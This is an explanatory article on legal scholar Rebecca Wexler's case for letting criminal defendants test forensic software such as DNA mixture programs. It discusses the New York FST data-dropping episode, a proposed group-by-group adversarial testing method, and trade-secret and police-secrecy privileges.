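# Rebecca Wexler on defense testing as a safeguard for AI evidence

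## Why Wexler wants defendants to test the software that accuses them

Rebecca Wexler is a professor at Columbia Law School who works on evidence law, secrecy and technology in US criminal cases. She argues that when the government uses software to accuse a person of a crime, that person's lawyers and experts must be able to examine and test the software. AI evidence here means the output of statistical or machine-learning software that police or prosecutors use to investigate or prove a crime, such as programs that interpret DNA, match faces or pick out gunshots from street noise.

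After graduating from Yale Law School in 2016, Wexler spent a year in the criminal defense practice of the Legal Aid Society in New York, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Her cases there involved phone tracking, DNA software and the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, according to *Rebecca Wexler*, a profile by Data & Society, a research institute where she also worked. In *Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article she wrote while at Legal Aid, Wexler reported that defendants regularly could not get information they needed for cross-examination because it was a trade secret. She then clerked for two federal judges and joined the law faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019. She was a senior policy advisor in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from January to June 2023, and she moved to Columbia in 2025.

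### How AI evidence enters a case

Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, take DNA mixtures as their running example. Wexler wrote the paper with five computer scientists: Rediet Abebe, Moritz Hardt, Angela Jin, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt. A swab from a gun or a door handle can hold cells from several people, and laboratories used to report many such mixtures as inconclusive. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a mixture points to a particular person. An analyst enters the DNA profile from the crime scene and the profile of the suspect, and the program returns a likelihood ratio. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, give the usual formula:

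LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the defense's hypothesis that an unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 supports the defense. The program calculates a ratio at each locus, a place on the genome where people carry different variants (alleles), and multiplies the results. A ratio of 156 means that the data are 156 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if an unrelated person did. It does not mean that the odds are 156 to 1 that the suspect contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence in the case. Specialists generally hold that there is no true ratio to check the program's answer against, even for a mixture a laboratory has made from known donors.

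The defense first sees this evidence in discovery, the exchange of information before trial. Discovery statutes and the constitutional rule from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) require prosecutors to disclose certain evidence, and the defense can subpoena developers for more. A judge then rules on admissibility, or whether the jury may hear the evidence. For expert testimony, US courts mostly use one of two tests. Under *Daubert* (1993), the judge decides whether the method is reliable and can consider whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely scientists accept it. The older *Frye* test, which some states keep, considers only whether the method is generally accepted in the relevant field. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

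### The argument for defense access

Wexler's argument starts from the fact that a program cannot answer the questions a lawyer would ask an eyewitness, such as how far away she stood and whether she has changed her story. Wexler (2024), in *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the traditional tools of cross-examination and detective work do not work on AI evidence. She credited this point to the legal scholar Andrea Roth, who wrote *Machine Testimony* (2017) and *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* (2023). The defense can still cross-examine the analyst who ran the program, but the analyst may know little about how it works. Courts and scholars also disagree about whether the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses extends to software.

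Abebe and colleagues argue that judges won't necessarily keep bad software out, because the rules of evidence are deliberately lenient, reflecting a policy of trusting juries to discount weak evidence. Even a judge who applied *Daubert* or *Frye* correctly would admit much imperfect evidence, and appeals courts defer to trial judges on admissibility. The system therefore depends on someone showing the jury what is wrong with the evidence.

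They argue that defense counsel is the only actor in the system with a duty to "probe, test, and challenge" the prosecution's evidence. They call this work adversarial scrutiny and compare defense lawyers to white hat hackers, who attack computer systems to find their weak points. Prosecutors must disclose certain evidence, but nobody expects them to attack their own case, and judges mostly rule on the arguments the parties bring. If the defense cannot examine the software, nobody in the courtroom has the job of looking for its flaws, and those flaws may stay hidden for as long as the secrecy lasts.

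Academic researchers, journalists and the developers themselves can find flaws in the software, as defendants can, and Wexler (2025), in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, accepts that criminal courts should not be the only institution that vets police methods. She also gives legislatures, regulators and civilian oversight bodies a role. She therefore claims that defense scrutiny is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

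Wexler's evidence about the stakes comes mostly from older forensic methods. She cites the National Registry of Exonerations, which reports that more than a quarter of the wrongful convictions in its database involved false or misleading forensic evidence. For twenty years, FBI analysts gave flawed testimony about hair comparisons, in cases that led to at least 32 death sentences. Human experts made those errors. The record shows that weak forensic evidence can survive in court for decades, but it does not provide an error rate for software.

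### Accuracy, fairness and police conduct

Wexler wants three things from defense access, and evidence for one of them is not always evidence for the others.

The most familiar reason for defense testing is that it can make verdicts more accurate. If a DNA program overstates the case against an innocent person, a defense expert who tests the program may be able to show the error.

Fairness to the accused is a separate aim, because a trial can reach the right result unfairly. In Washington Monthly, Wexler described the case of Michael Robinson, who faced the death penalty in Pennsylvania. DNA software linked him to a bandanna found near the crime scene, and he could not get the software's source code (the program as its programmers wrote it). The jury acquitted him, but Wexler still objects that he was tried without being able to contest evidence the jurors were weighing.

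The same article describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board turned down after the COMPAS risk assessment program rated him high risk. He found that an evaluator had wrongly answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues. He compared results with other prisoners and found one whose score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when an evaluator changed that answer alone. A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody changed it before Rodríguez's next hearing. A parole score is not evidence of a crime, so the case is peripheral to Wexler's subject, but it shows an affected person finding an error that the officials responsible had missed.

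Her remaining aim is to expose unlawful police conduct. Police use of a surveillance tool can violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, even if the tool is perfectly accurate. Many leading Fourth Amendment rulings exist because a defendant learned what the police had done and challenged it.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The best test case for whether defense scrutiny finds real problems is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner built for its own crime laboratory. Two laboratory scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, invented it, and outside consultants wrote the code. ProPublica reported that in 2010 a state panel of DNA experts voted unanimously to recommend FST without having access to the code. The laboratory began using FST in 2011 and by its own estimate applied it in about 1,350 cases,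 some from as far away as Montana and Texas.

Almost immediately, the laboratory found a mathematical problem that could skew results. It took FST offline, had parts of it recoded and put it back into use that summer. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes a later affidavit in which Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, acknowledged this. The laboratory ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation study, a test on samples with known answers. It also did not tell the state oversight commission about the change.

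For the next five years the laboratory refused to show defense lawyers the code, which it called proprietary. Legal Aid obtained the validation data and used them in a long hearing in Brooklyn, where Bruce Budowle, an architect of the FBI's DNA database, called the laboratory's statistical methods "not defensible". One member of the state panel that had approved FST testified that he would now vote against it. In November 2014 Judge Mark Dwyer became the first state judge to exclude FST results, according to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, a republished ProPublica investigation. Almost every other judge let them in. Defense lawyers also wrote their own version of the program from its published description and ran it on the validation data. On the website of CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, they recall that its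 results often matched FST's but sometimes did not, and that they could not tell which program was wrong.

The code came out through the case of Kevin Johnson, whom police arrested in the Bronx in April 2015 after finding two guns in his former girlfriend's apartment. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defense the code in June 2016, according to Pacific Standard, or in July, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She attached a protective order, which lets the other side see sensitive information but limits its use and sharing.

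Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensics consulting firm, reviewed the code for Johnson. He found that FST discarded data in ways its users would not necessarily notice. At each locus, the program added up how common the alleles in the evidence were in each of four population groups. If the sum reached 97% in any group, the program removed that locus from the whole calculation, whether it pointed toward the suspect or away. For example, if a mixture lacks an allele that the suspect carries, that counts in the suspect's favor, but removing the locus discards this evidence. Adams wrote that, pending more rigorous testing, the correctness of FST's behavior "should be seriously questioned." Days before the hearing on admissibility, prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence against Johnson. In October 2017 Caproni lifted her protective order at ProPublica's request, and the news organization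 published the code.

The laboratory called Adams's criticisms stylistic and said FST's calculations were reliable. Lien stated in an affidavit that the 2011 change had not affected the program's methodology and so had not needed the commission's approval. By then the laboratory had replaced FST with another program, STRmix, and it attributed the switch to changing FBI standards.

Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study, and found that the function discarded data in 104 of them, or 23.7%. They then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, for 28,000 comparisons in all. The function turned a correct exclusion into a false inclusion in five of these and did the reverse in four. It also changed the results for real contributors, moving 36 of 1,245 comparisons to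 a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale of strength. The team included Adams and two defense lawyers, so it had an interest in the outcome. But it also reported the changes that helped defendants, and it found no sign that anyone had meant to disadvantage the defense.

A second study, *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool*, used a near copy of FST's model on three-person mixtures and also found effects in both directions. Dropping a locus usually favored suspects with rare alleles and often hurt suspects with common ones. Buckleton and Curran (2020) describe the same 97% rule in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*. John Buckleton developed STRmix and so had a commercial interest, but nobody in the dispute denies that the function existed.

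These measurements undercut the laboratory's position that the change was too minor to report, since a function that alters almost a quarter of the validation samples is part of the method. Wexler's 2017 description of the function as "likely to aid prosecutors" is also stronger than the mixed results support. In her Senate testimony, she more carefully described an undisclosed function that discarded data, and did not mention whom it helped. Neither study identifies anyone wrongly convicted because of FST. The episode does support her claim about who looks for flaws. The state panel had approved the program without seeing its code, the laboratory had not disclosed the change, and the flaw came to light when a judge let a defense expert read the program.

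### The Stingray

A Stingray is a surveillance device that imitates a cell tower so that nearby phones reveal information, including their location. Wexler often returns to this example, although it is not AI evidence, because it shows how a defendant can uncover a secret police method. She writes in *Law Enforcement Privilege* that for more than a decade, police across the country used these devices without warrants and hid them from defendants and judges. Some officers lied about the technology in court, and prosecutors sometimes dropped cases to avoid describing it. The government claimed a legal right to keep police methods secret.

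Police arrested Daniel Rigmaiden in 2008 for wire fraud and identity theft. He insisted that they must have used a secret device to find him, and he represented himself from prison while he tried to prove it. In a 14,000-page court file, he noticed a handwritten note with the word "Stingray". He had no internet access in prison, so he told a paralegal over the phone what to search for, as Business Insider's *How an obsessive recluse blew the lid off the secret technology* recounts. Internet searches led to a manufacturer's brochure and a purchase order from the police department that had arrested him, according to Washington Monthly. WNYC's *When Your Conspiracy Theory Is True* describes Rigmaiden as a convicted felon who had spent years building a tax fraud scheme.

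His discovery led several courts to hold that police need a warrant to use a Stingray, and it led the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to adopt policies in 2015 that require one. A 2023 inspector general's report found that the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not always follow the rules.

This is strong evidence that defendants can expose unlawful policing, as Wexler hopes, because the practice stayed hidden from courts and legislatures until a defendant uncovered it. It doesn't show whether a program's output is accurate. The defendant also needed years to spend on the search and a stray note in a file. That is a reason to make access routine, but also a reason not to treat his success as typical, since nobody knows how many other defendants searched and found nothing.

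### The errors she listed for the Senate

In January 2024 Wexler gave the Senate committee a list of harms that AI evidence had already caused or might cause. By then, at least six people had allegedly been wrongly arrested or jailed because of mistaken face recognition matches. An AI system for estimating height and weight from a photograph did worse than people with no special training. In Chicago, police found no corroborating evidence of gunfire in 90% of the deployments prompted by a gunshot detection system, and officers responding to its alerts used force on at least 82 people. Two DNA programs analyzed the same mixture and disagreed about whether it contained a murder defendant's DNA.

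An alert without corroboration is not always a false alarm, since a shot may leave no trace that police can find. The arrests came from face recognition used as an investigative lead, long before any jury would have weighed a match. Journalists, academic researchers and a city inspector general brought most of the problems on the list to light. The examples support Wexler's premise that AI evidence goes wrong in ways that matter, but they do little to show that the defense is the one to catch the errors, so she has to rely on cases like FST for that.

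### Guilty pleas

Most US criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and a right to challenge software before a jury does little for a defendant who never faces one. Only a small share of FST cases, for example, went to trial, and defense lawyers told ProPublica that most defendants with unfavorable results pleaded guilty. One lawyer said the prospect of a jury hearing those results "could really warp the plea bargaining process".

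Abebe and colleagues answer that the defense has to start scrutinizing the software before the plea. They argue, crediting the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, that the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of effective counsel during plea negotiations may require defense lawyers to investigate and test forensic evidence early. The defense should ask for information about the software as soon as possible after a case begins. A lawyer who knows that a program performs poorly on mixtures like the one in the client's case can advise against a plea or bargain for a better one.

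The reply is sound only if defendants get access quickly, and Johnson did not. The order to hand over the code came more than a year after his arrest. He pleaded guilty in May 2017, even though prosecutors had withdrawn the DNA evidence, and when Caproni sentenced him to 28 months that August, he had already served almost all of it. A defendant in his position who was offered a shorter sentence at the start would have had good reason to take it and leave the software unexamined.

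## How a defense test of the software would work

Abebe and colleagues noted in 2022 that scholars had called for defendants to see source code or receive more information before trial, but that few had given technical details about how the defense would then use it. They proposed robust adversarial testing, in which the defense picks groups of test cases that resemble the client's case, and the tool must perform acceptably on every group.

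### Limits of source code review

An expert who reads the source code of a DNA program can check whether it follows the statistical method its developers describe, and may find mistakes. But reading the code does not show how often the program is wrong. A program can follow its method exactly and still give wrong answers on certain samples because the method handles them badly. Abebe and colleagues therefore argue that the defense also needs the executable, the version of the program that a computer can run.

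The developers of STRmix are more skeptical of code review. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, listed 18 coding faults found in several DNA programs after their release. Testing, ordinary use or repeat calculations exposed all 18, and independent code review exposed none. One fault was in EuroForMix, whose code anyone can read. For a person who had contributed DNA to a four-person mixture, EuroForMix gave a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, while STRmix gave about 60 billion billion. EuroForMix's developer found the fault and pointed Buckleton's team to the exact section of code, but the team still struggled to see the error.

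The list includes only faults that the team had some connection with, and the team has a commercial interest in STRmix. The list also gives no count of outside reviews that found nothing, so it cannot show how often a review fails.

Schwartz (2024), in *When Disciplines Disagree*, defends code review as a fundamental way to check software, and reports that a defendant's review of STRmix revealed an error that had affected sixty cases. Buckleton and colleagues describe what appears to be the same error but credit its discovery to a laboratory in Queensland, Australia, which noticed in December 2014 that two calculations for the same person gave slightly different ratios. Their count of Queensland cases also comes to sixty, with the reported ratio changing slightly in 23 and not at all in 37. Their account is more detailed, but it comes from the people who made the error.

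The defense used both methods on FST, the New York program that discarded data. Buckleton and colleagues, relying on an email from the defense expert Nathaniel Adams, write that analysts ran their copy of FST on one of the laboratory's own validation samples and got a different ratio from the published one. The analysts traced the difference to the function that dropped loci. Buckleton and colleagues accept that someone reading the code could also have found the function, since a comment described it. They support a defendant's right to see source code, but they expect a review to find few faults unless the expert also tests the program.

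### Averages and individual cases

Validation studies run the software and produce error rates, but each rate is an average over samples that the study's designers chose, which may be quite different from the defendant's. Abebe and colleagues imagine a tool that is right about 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%. A defendant whose sample falls in that 1% would get a wrong result despite the tool's excellent average. They cite a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that describes more than 20 factors affecting DNA programs, including the number of contributors, the quantity of DNA, each person's share of it and the presence of close relatives.

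Flores, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, measured such differences with simulated mixtures from 83 human groups. False inclusions, in which the analysis links someone to a mixture they did not contribute to, were more common in mixtures with more contributors and in groups with lower genetic diversity, whose members share more alleles. The highest rate in any group was 0.015% for three contributors and 0.93% for six. The team used one free program and did not test STRmix or its main competitor, TrueAllele, so these figures do not apply to those programs. But they show that one overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of sample.

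The fault in EuroForMix, a program in use, affected mainly or only four-person mixtures, so a study of simpler mixtures could have missed it. When Buckleton and colleagues reran 13 four-person mixtures on the corrected version, the likelihood ratio changed by a factor of more than 1,000 in 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors.

Some defense lawyers suspect a similar mismatch in their own cases. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defense. One had seen no study of how a widely used gunshot detector performs in big cities, where large buildings and loud traffic might affect it. Another felt that developers were not testing DNA software on mixtures as complex as those in real cases.

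### The definition

Abebe and colleagues define the test as follows. A tool A passes if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in the family F

- A is the tool. It takes an input from Z, the set of all possible inputs, and returns an output. For DNA software, the input is the profiles from the crime scene and the suspect, and the output is a likelihood ratio.
- Q is a distribution over Z, which in practice means one kind of test case, such as two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). A set of real samples of that kind stands in for it.
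- F is the family, or collection, of distributions that the defense chooses.
- check is a rule that measures the tool's performance on Q and returns Pass or Fail, for example by comparing an error rate with a limit.

Suppose the evidence is a two-person mixture with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, and one person probably contributed between two and four times as much as the other. The paper's example of a suitable family consists of three groups of two-person mixtures. The first group matches the case on quantity of DNA, the second on the manufacturer of the laboratory equipment, and the third on the ratio between the contributors. The tool has to pass on all three, so good results on two groups cannot make up for a failure on the other.

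The definition generalizes multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in research on fair prediction in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score that is right on average but too high for one group of patients and too low for another. Multicalibration requires the score to be approximately calibrated in every group of a specified collection, even if the groups overlap. Robust adversarial testing also sets a requirement for every group, but lets the defense replace calibration with another measure of performance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require the groups to be sufficiently large. How much data is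 needed to build such a predictor had been an open question for almost a decade, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). Checking a finished predictor can also take more computation than building a good one when the collection of groups is very large, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. A defense expert who tests a few chosen groups largely avoids that difficulty, but still needs enough samples in each group.

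### The three steps

The defense first assembles the test data. Ideally it would have a database of every possible input and its correct answer. Abebe and colleagues suggest pooling the samples from existing validation studies instead. One public collection, PROVEDIt, has several hundred mixtures of DNA from two, three and four people. The defense also has to know the samples' features to sort them into groups, and laboratories do not always report them. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five validation reports on STRmix from four US laboratories. Each report described its main test samples as "varying" in features such as the quantity of DNA, and the reports often gave ranges for only a few features.

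Next, the defense chooses the groups. It picks a feature of the client's sample, such as 100 picograms of DNA, and takes all the test samples that roughly match, perhaps those with 95 to 105 picograms. It repeats this for other features and for combinations of them. With 20 features, there are 20 groups that match on one feature, 190 that match on two and 1,140 that match on three.

Other groups can be based on who the possible contributors are. In a 2022 poster about the method, Abebe and colleagues discuss a Hasidic man from Williamsburg, Brooklyn, whose conviction for assault relied heavily on DNA software that nobody had tested on such a genetically insulated population. For a case like his, one group they suggest is two-person mixtures from that population.

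Nobody knows the true features of a crime scene sample, so the analyst estimates the number of contributors and enters the estimate into the program. In one New York validation study that Jin and colleagues examined, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these mixtures then produced false exclusions. Two of the other reports describe giving the software the correct number, which the analyst in a real case does not have. A defense test should therefore use analysts' estimates and include mixtures with more people than the analyst counted in the crime scene sample in the client's case.

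The last step is to choose a measure of performance and a passing mark. The measure could be the rate of false inclusions, for which the poster uses a limit of 10% as an example. Abebe and colleagues let the defense set the mark, with guidance from researchers about what their field currently accepts. They point out that a program that reads handwritten digits with 80% accuracy would no longer be acceptable, because other programs do much better. Jin and colleagues found that the validation reports often set no explicit standard and used words such as "high" and "close" instead. In the Maryland State Police laboratory's study, STRmix's error rate reached 1.3% for false inclusions and 16% for false exclusions, and the laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected".

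A false inclusion rate measures how often the software wrongly includes non-contributors, but not whether its ratios are too high. A juror may react very differently to a ratio of 156 than to one of 66 million, the two figures in Kevin Johnson's case. The defense can partly check the size of the ratios. If they are sound, no more than about 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. Testing that takes a few thousand comparisons, but confirming a ratio of 66 million the same way would take about 200 million.

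### An invented example

Suppose a DNA program is tested 2,000 times, each time comparing a different mixture with a person who did not contribute to it. The program wrongly includes the person in 20 of those tests. The defendant's sample is a four-person mixture with very little DNA, and 100 of the test mixtures are similar. The defense sets an error limit of 5%, and the program passes for a group of mixtures only if an expert can be 95% confident that its error rate for that group is below the limit.

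| Test samples | Number | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | under 2% | Pass |
| Samples like the defendant's | 100 | 15 | 15% | about 22% | Fail |
| Those that also match the laboratory's equipment | 8 | 0 | 0% | about 31% | Fail |

Fifteen of the 20 errors fall among the 100 samples that resemble the defendant's. This is unlikely to be chance, since a program with a true error rate of 5% would make 15 or more errors in 100 tests less than 0.1% of the time. On the other 1,900 samples, the program errs only about 0.3% of the time. A laboratory could truthfully testify to a 1% error rate, and the jury would not know that the rate for samples like the defendant's was 15 times as high.

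The group of eight fails for a different reason. Abebe and colleagues specify that the check fails when a group is too small to estimate performance with high confidence. The program made no mistakes on these eight samples, but a program that was wrong 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all eight right. To pass at a 5% error limit, the program would need at least 59 samples without an error.

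Real studies can fall short of that number. Jin and colleagues report that the main accuracy tests included 17 five-person mixtures in the Maryland study and 40 in the New York study. If each mixture counts as one test, the upper bounds on the error rate would be about 16% and 7% even with a perfect score. Laboratories can get more data by comparing each mixture with many people, but results from the same mixture are not independent.

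### Disputes over the choice of groups

One objection is that the defense could search for samples on which the tool is known to fail and call them a group. Abebe and colleagues answer that the rules of evidence already limit the choice, because a judge can exclude test results that are irrelevant to the case. That would stop a lawyer from using six-person mixtures to attack a result from a clean two-person sample. It would do less to stop a lawyer from trying fifty reasonable groups and presenting the worst result, because evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make an important fact more or less probable. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle what happens when prosecutors contest the defense's choices. They also warn that a family with too many groups, or overly specific ones, could rule out all statistical software.

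The defense could make its choices more credible by writing down the groups, the measure and the passing mark before running the tool. The definition does not require this, but if the defense doesn't do it, prosecutors can fairly ask how many other groups it tried.

Judges have some experience with this question. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In a third, *Lewis*, the court used similar reasoning to admit some results and exclude others. Those judges compared the samples with the laboratory's own limits. More disagreement is likely under robust adversarial testing, because the defense would set the limits.

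### Failures by chance

Testing many groups also produces some failures by chance. If each check wrongly fails a sound tool 5% of the time, the chance that the tool fails at least one of 20 independent checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Groups that share samples are not independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. An expert can correct for this by lowering the false-alarm rate of each check to 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, but stricter checks miss more real faults unless the groups are larger. Abebe and colleagues treat statistical significance as part of the check, so an expert could build in this correction, but they do not specify a correction.

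Failing every group that lacks enough data makes false alarms even more common. Suppose a program's true error rate is 2%, well below the 5% limit, and the defense tests it on 100 samples. Under the rule in the invented example, it can make at most one error and still pass, so it would fail about 60% of the time. This puts the burden of proof on the software, which is defensible when prosecutors are using it to convict someone. But "Fail" can then mean either that the tool did badly or that nobody has tested it enough, and a jury that hears only that word cannot tell which. The paper mentions the alternative of reporting the tool's worst measured performance instead of a pass or fail. An expert who also reported the number of samples and errors in each group would avoid the confusion.

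### Badly posed questions

Some software is flawed before any testing begins because the thing it is meant to measure has no sound definition. Abebe and colleagues imagine prosecutors offering a score for "latent criminality" based on a person's face. There are no correct answers to test such a score against, so the defense should challenge the concept itself. Bail risk scores are a less extreme case. Scholars have criticized some of them for treating a missed court date as the same kind of risk as fleeing or violently hurting someone. Such a score might predict this combined category accurately and pass every check, but still mislead the judge about how dangerous a defendant is. According to the paper, trouble finding suitable data or an accepted measure is an imperfect warning sign, so the lawyer has to notice the problem some other way.

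### Use since 2022

Between 2023 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a full run of robust adversarial testing on a real forensic tool, or a paper devoted to criticizing the method. The 2022 poster listed the method's technical feasibility as a subject for future work. Jin and Salehi showed some of their interviewees a storyboard of a public defender designing such a test, but nobody ran one. Jin and colleagues cite the method and support adversarial audits, but they analyzed laboratories' reports rather than testing the software. Two of them, Jin and Rediet Abebe, also helped write the 2022 paper.

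The nearest precedent is a 2019 study, done before the proposal, in which Matthews and colleagues examined FST's data-dropping function. They showed that outsiders with a working copy of a program and its validation samples can measure a specific fault. But they compared two versions of the program across all the mixtures, and did not set a passing mark or choose groups to match a particular defendant's sample.

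## What the defense needs in order to test, and what blocks it

To run the test that Abebe and colleagues designed, the defense needs a working copy of the program, samples with known answers, records of how the laboratory used the program, and an expert to interpret them. Companies often withhold the program as a trade secret, and police withhold it as a confidential investigative method. Both rely on an evidentiary privilege, a legal right to withhold relevant information from a court case. Wexler wants to end the companies' privilege in criminal cases and narrow the one that police use. Even then, most defendants would need someone else to pay for the expert.

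### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a business because its competitors do not have it. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She calls the privilege ahistorical and argues that it harms defendants and gives companies more protection than trade secret law does. She says companies do not need it, because a judge can require disclosure under a protective order.

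Wexler argued for protective orders before the Senate in 2024. Trade secret law exists to stop business competitors from taking secrets, and she sees no good reason to use it to block cross-examination. Judges in civil cases commonly order companies to show their secrets to the other side under a protective order. A defense lawyer who violated one could face a lawsuit from the company, professional discipline and punishment for criminal contempt. Companies generally have less protection when they share secrets in ordinary business negotiations.

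The best-known ruling against Wexler's position is *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, usually called *People v. Chubbs*. California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder, relying on a DNA result from TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program sold by Cybergenetics. Chubbs asked for the source code, and the trial judge ordered its disclosure. In January 2015 an appeals court overturned the order. A California statute lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and the court held that Chubbs had not shown a specific need for the code.

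That standard requires a lawyer to explain why the code matters before anyone on the defense side has read it. For example, no defense lawyer could have named FST's data-dropping function in a request before an expert had examined the program.

Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, has argued that the defense does not need TrueAllele's code, because people can judge a program by testing it on samples with known answers. He testified in an Ohio case that five peer-reviewed papers had validated TrueAllele. In a New Jersey case, *State v. Pickett*, he added that an expert reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code. He has also warned that a competitor who obtained the code could copy it. If that happened often, companies would have less reason to develop such software. New York's highest court accepted part of this reasoning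 in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), concluding that outsiders could validate TrueAllele by using a free trial on a known sample.

Perlin has a point that testing can find faults that someone reading the code would miss, as the list compiled by STRmix's developers suggests. But that supports giving the defense a working copy of the software, which companies also resist. Defenders told Jin and Salehi that companies had claimed trade secrecy over executables and even over descriptions of how the software works. A free trial on a known sample also falls far short of robust adversarial testing, which can require dozens of samples in each group.

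The worry about copying is harder to dismiss, and some of Wexler's own joint work supports it. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), she and Kenneth Bamberger, Ran Canetti, Shafi Goldwasser and Evan Zimmerman point out that a nondisclosure agreement does not prevent a leak and only lets the secret's owner seek damages afterward. Even people who obey a protective order cannot forget what they have read, and may later profit from it at the owner's expense. Still, this harm seems small next to the risk of a wrongful conviction, and a judge can reduce it by limiting access to experts who do not work for competitors.

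A protective order is useful only if an expert can work under its terms. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics first offered to let the defense's experts inspect the code under tight restrictions, with liability of $1 million if they mishandled it. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access on more workable terms. A technology law specialist told Jin and Salehi about an unnamed company whose "truly bonkers" nondisclosure agreements, read strictly, barred an expert who found a fault from telling the court about it without the company's permission. Wexler's remedy will work only if judges reject terms like these.

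She has asked Congress to settle the question by statute, which it can do because Federal Rule of Evidence 501 gives it authority over privileges in federal courts. She cited as a model the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, a bill that would have ended the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced versions of it in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. Even if Congress passed such a bill, state courts, which handle most criminal cases, could keep their own privileges. Jin and Salehi also say that laws covering only software used as "evidence" may not apply to face recognition when police use it only as an investigative lead.

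### Police secrecy

The law enforcement privilege lets police and prosecutors use the results of an investigative method in court while hiding how the method works. Judges created the privilege through their rulings. When a court finds that it applies, the court still weighs the need for secrecy against the defendant's need for the information. Wexler counted more than 1,100 federal opinions over about forty years that mention the privilege. That count includes opinions that rejected the claim and leaves out disputes that ended without a written opinion, so it does not show how often police succeed.

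Wexler accepts that some methods stop working once suspects know about them. One of her examples is an FBI hacking tool that identified visitors to websites carrying child sexual abuse material. Someone leaked it to Reddit, and within twelve hours developers had fixed the flaw it exploited, which made the tool useless. She therefore opposes abolishing the privilege. Without it, prosecutors who relied on such a tool would have to choose in every case between exposing it and dropping the charges. Police might also investigate twice, first with the secret method and then with one they were willing to describe, so that neither the defendant nor the judge would know about the first.

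Wexler objects to how courts decide whether the privilege applies. They ask whether disclosure could help criminals evade the police, but disclosing almost any method could do that. Judges also review the secret material with only the government present, so nobody challenges what the government tells them.

Wexler proposes that judges ask how the police protected the information before the dispute began. For example, they could ask whether people with access had signed nondisclosure agreements, had to return the material after each investigation, or could use it only at a secure location. Police can answer such questions in open court without revealing the secret. The judge should normally order disclosure if the police were careless with the information, or if they were careful but a protective order can match or exceed their safeguards.

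In *United States v. Pirosko*, police established probable cause with software that monitors internet file sharing. Joseph Pirosko wanted a copy to test its reliability, hoping to suppress evidence and contest the government's proof of guilt. A federal judge in Ohio refused in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015, reasoning that disclosure could frustrate future surveillance. Pirosko received a twenty-year sentence. In another Ohio case, *United States v. Clements*, a judge refused to give the defense a working copy of a surveillance program even though its output was the only evidence for several charges.

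Wexler points out that the developer of the software in *Pirosko* advertises having trained more than 10,000 officers in 102 countries. Contracts could at most bind those officers to secrecy, while a court could also threaten a defense expert with criminal contempt. Her comparison is convincing for the working copy that Pirosko requested, because officers use the program themselves, but it would be weaker for source code, which the developer may never have shown them. The developer may also have trained fewer officers by 2013.

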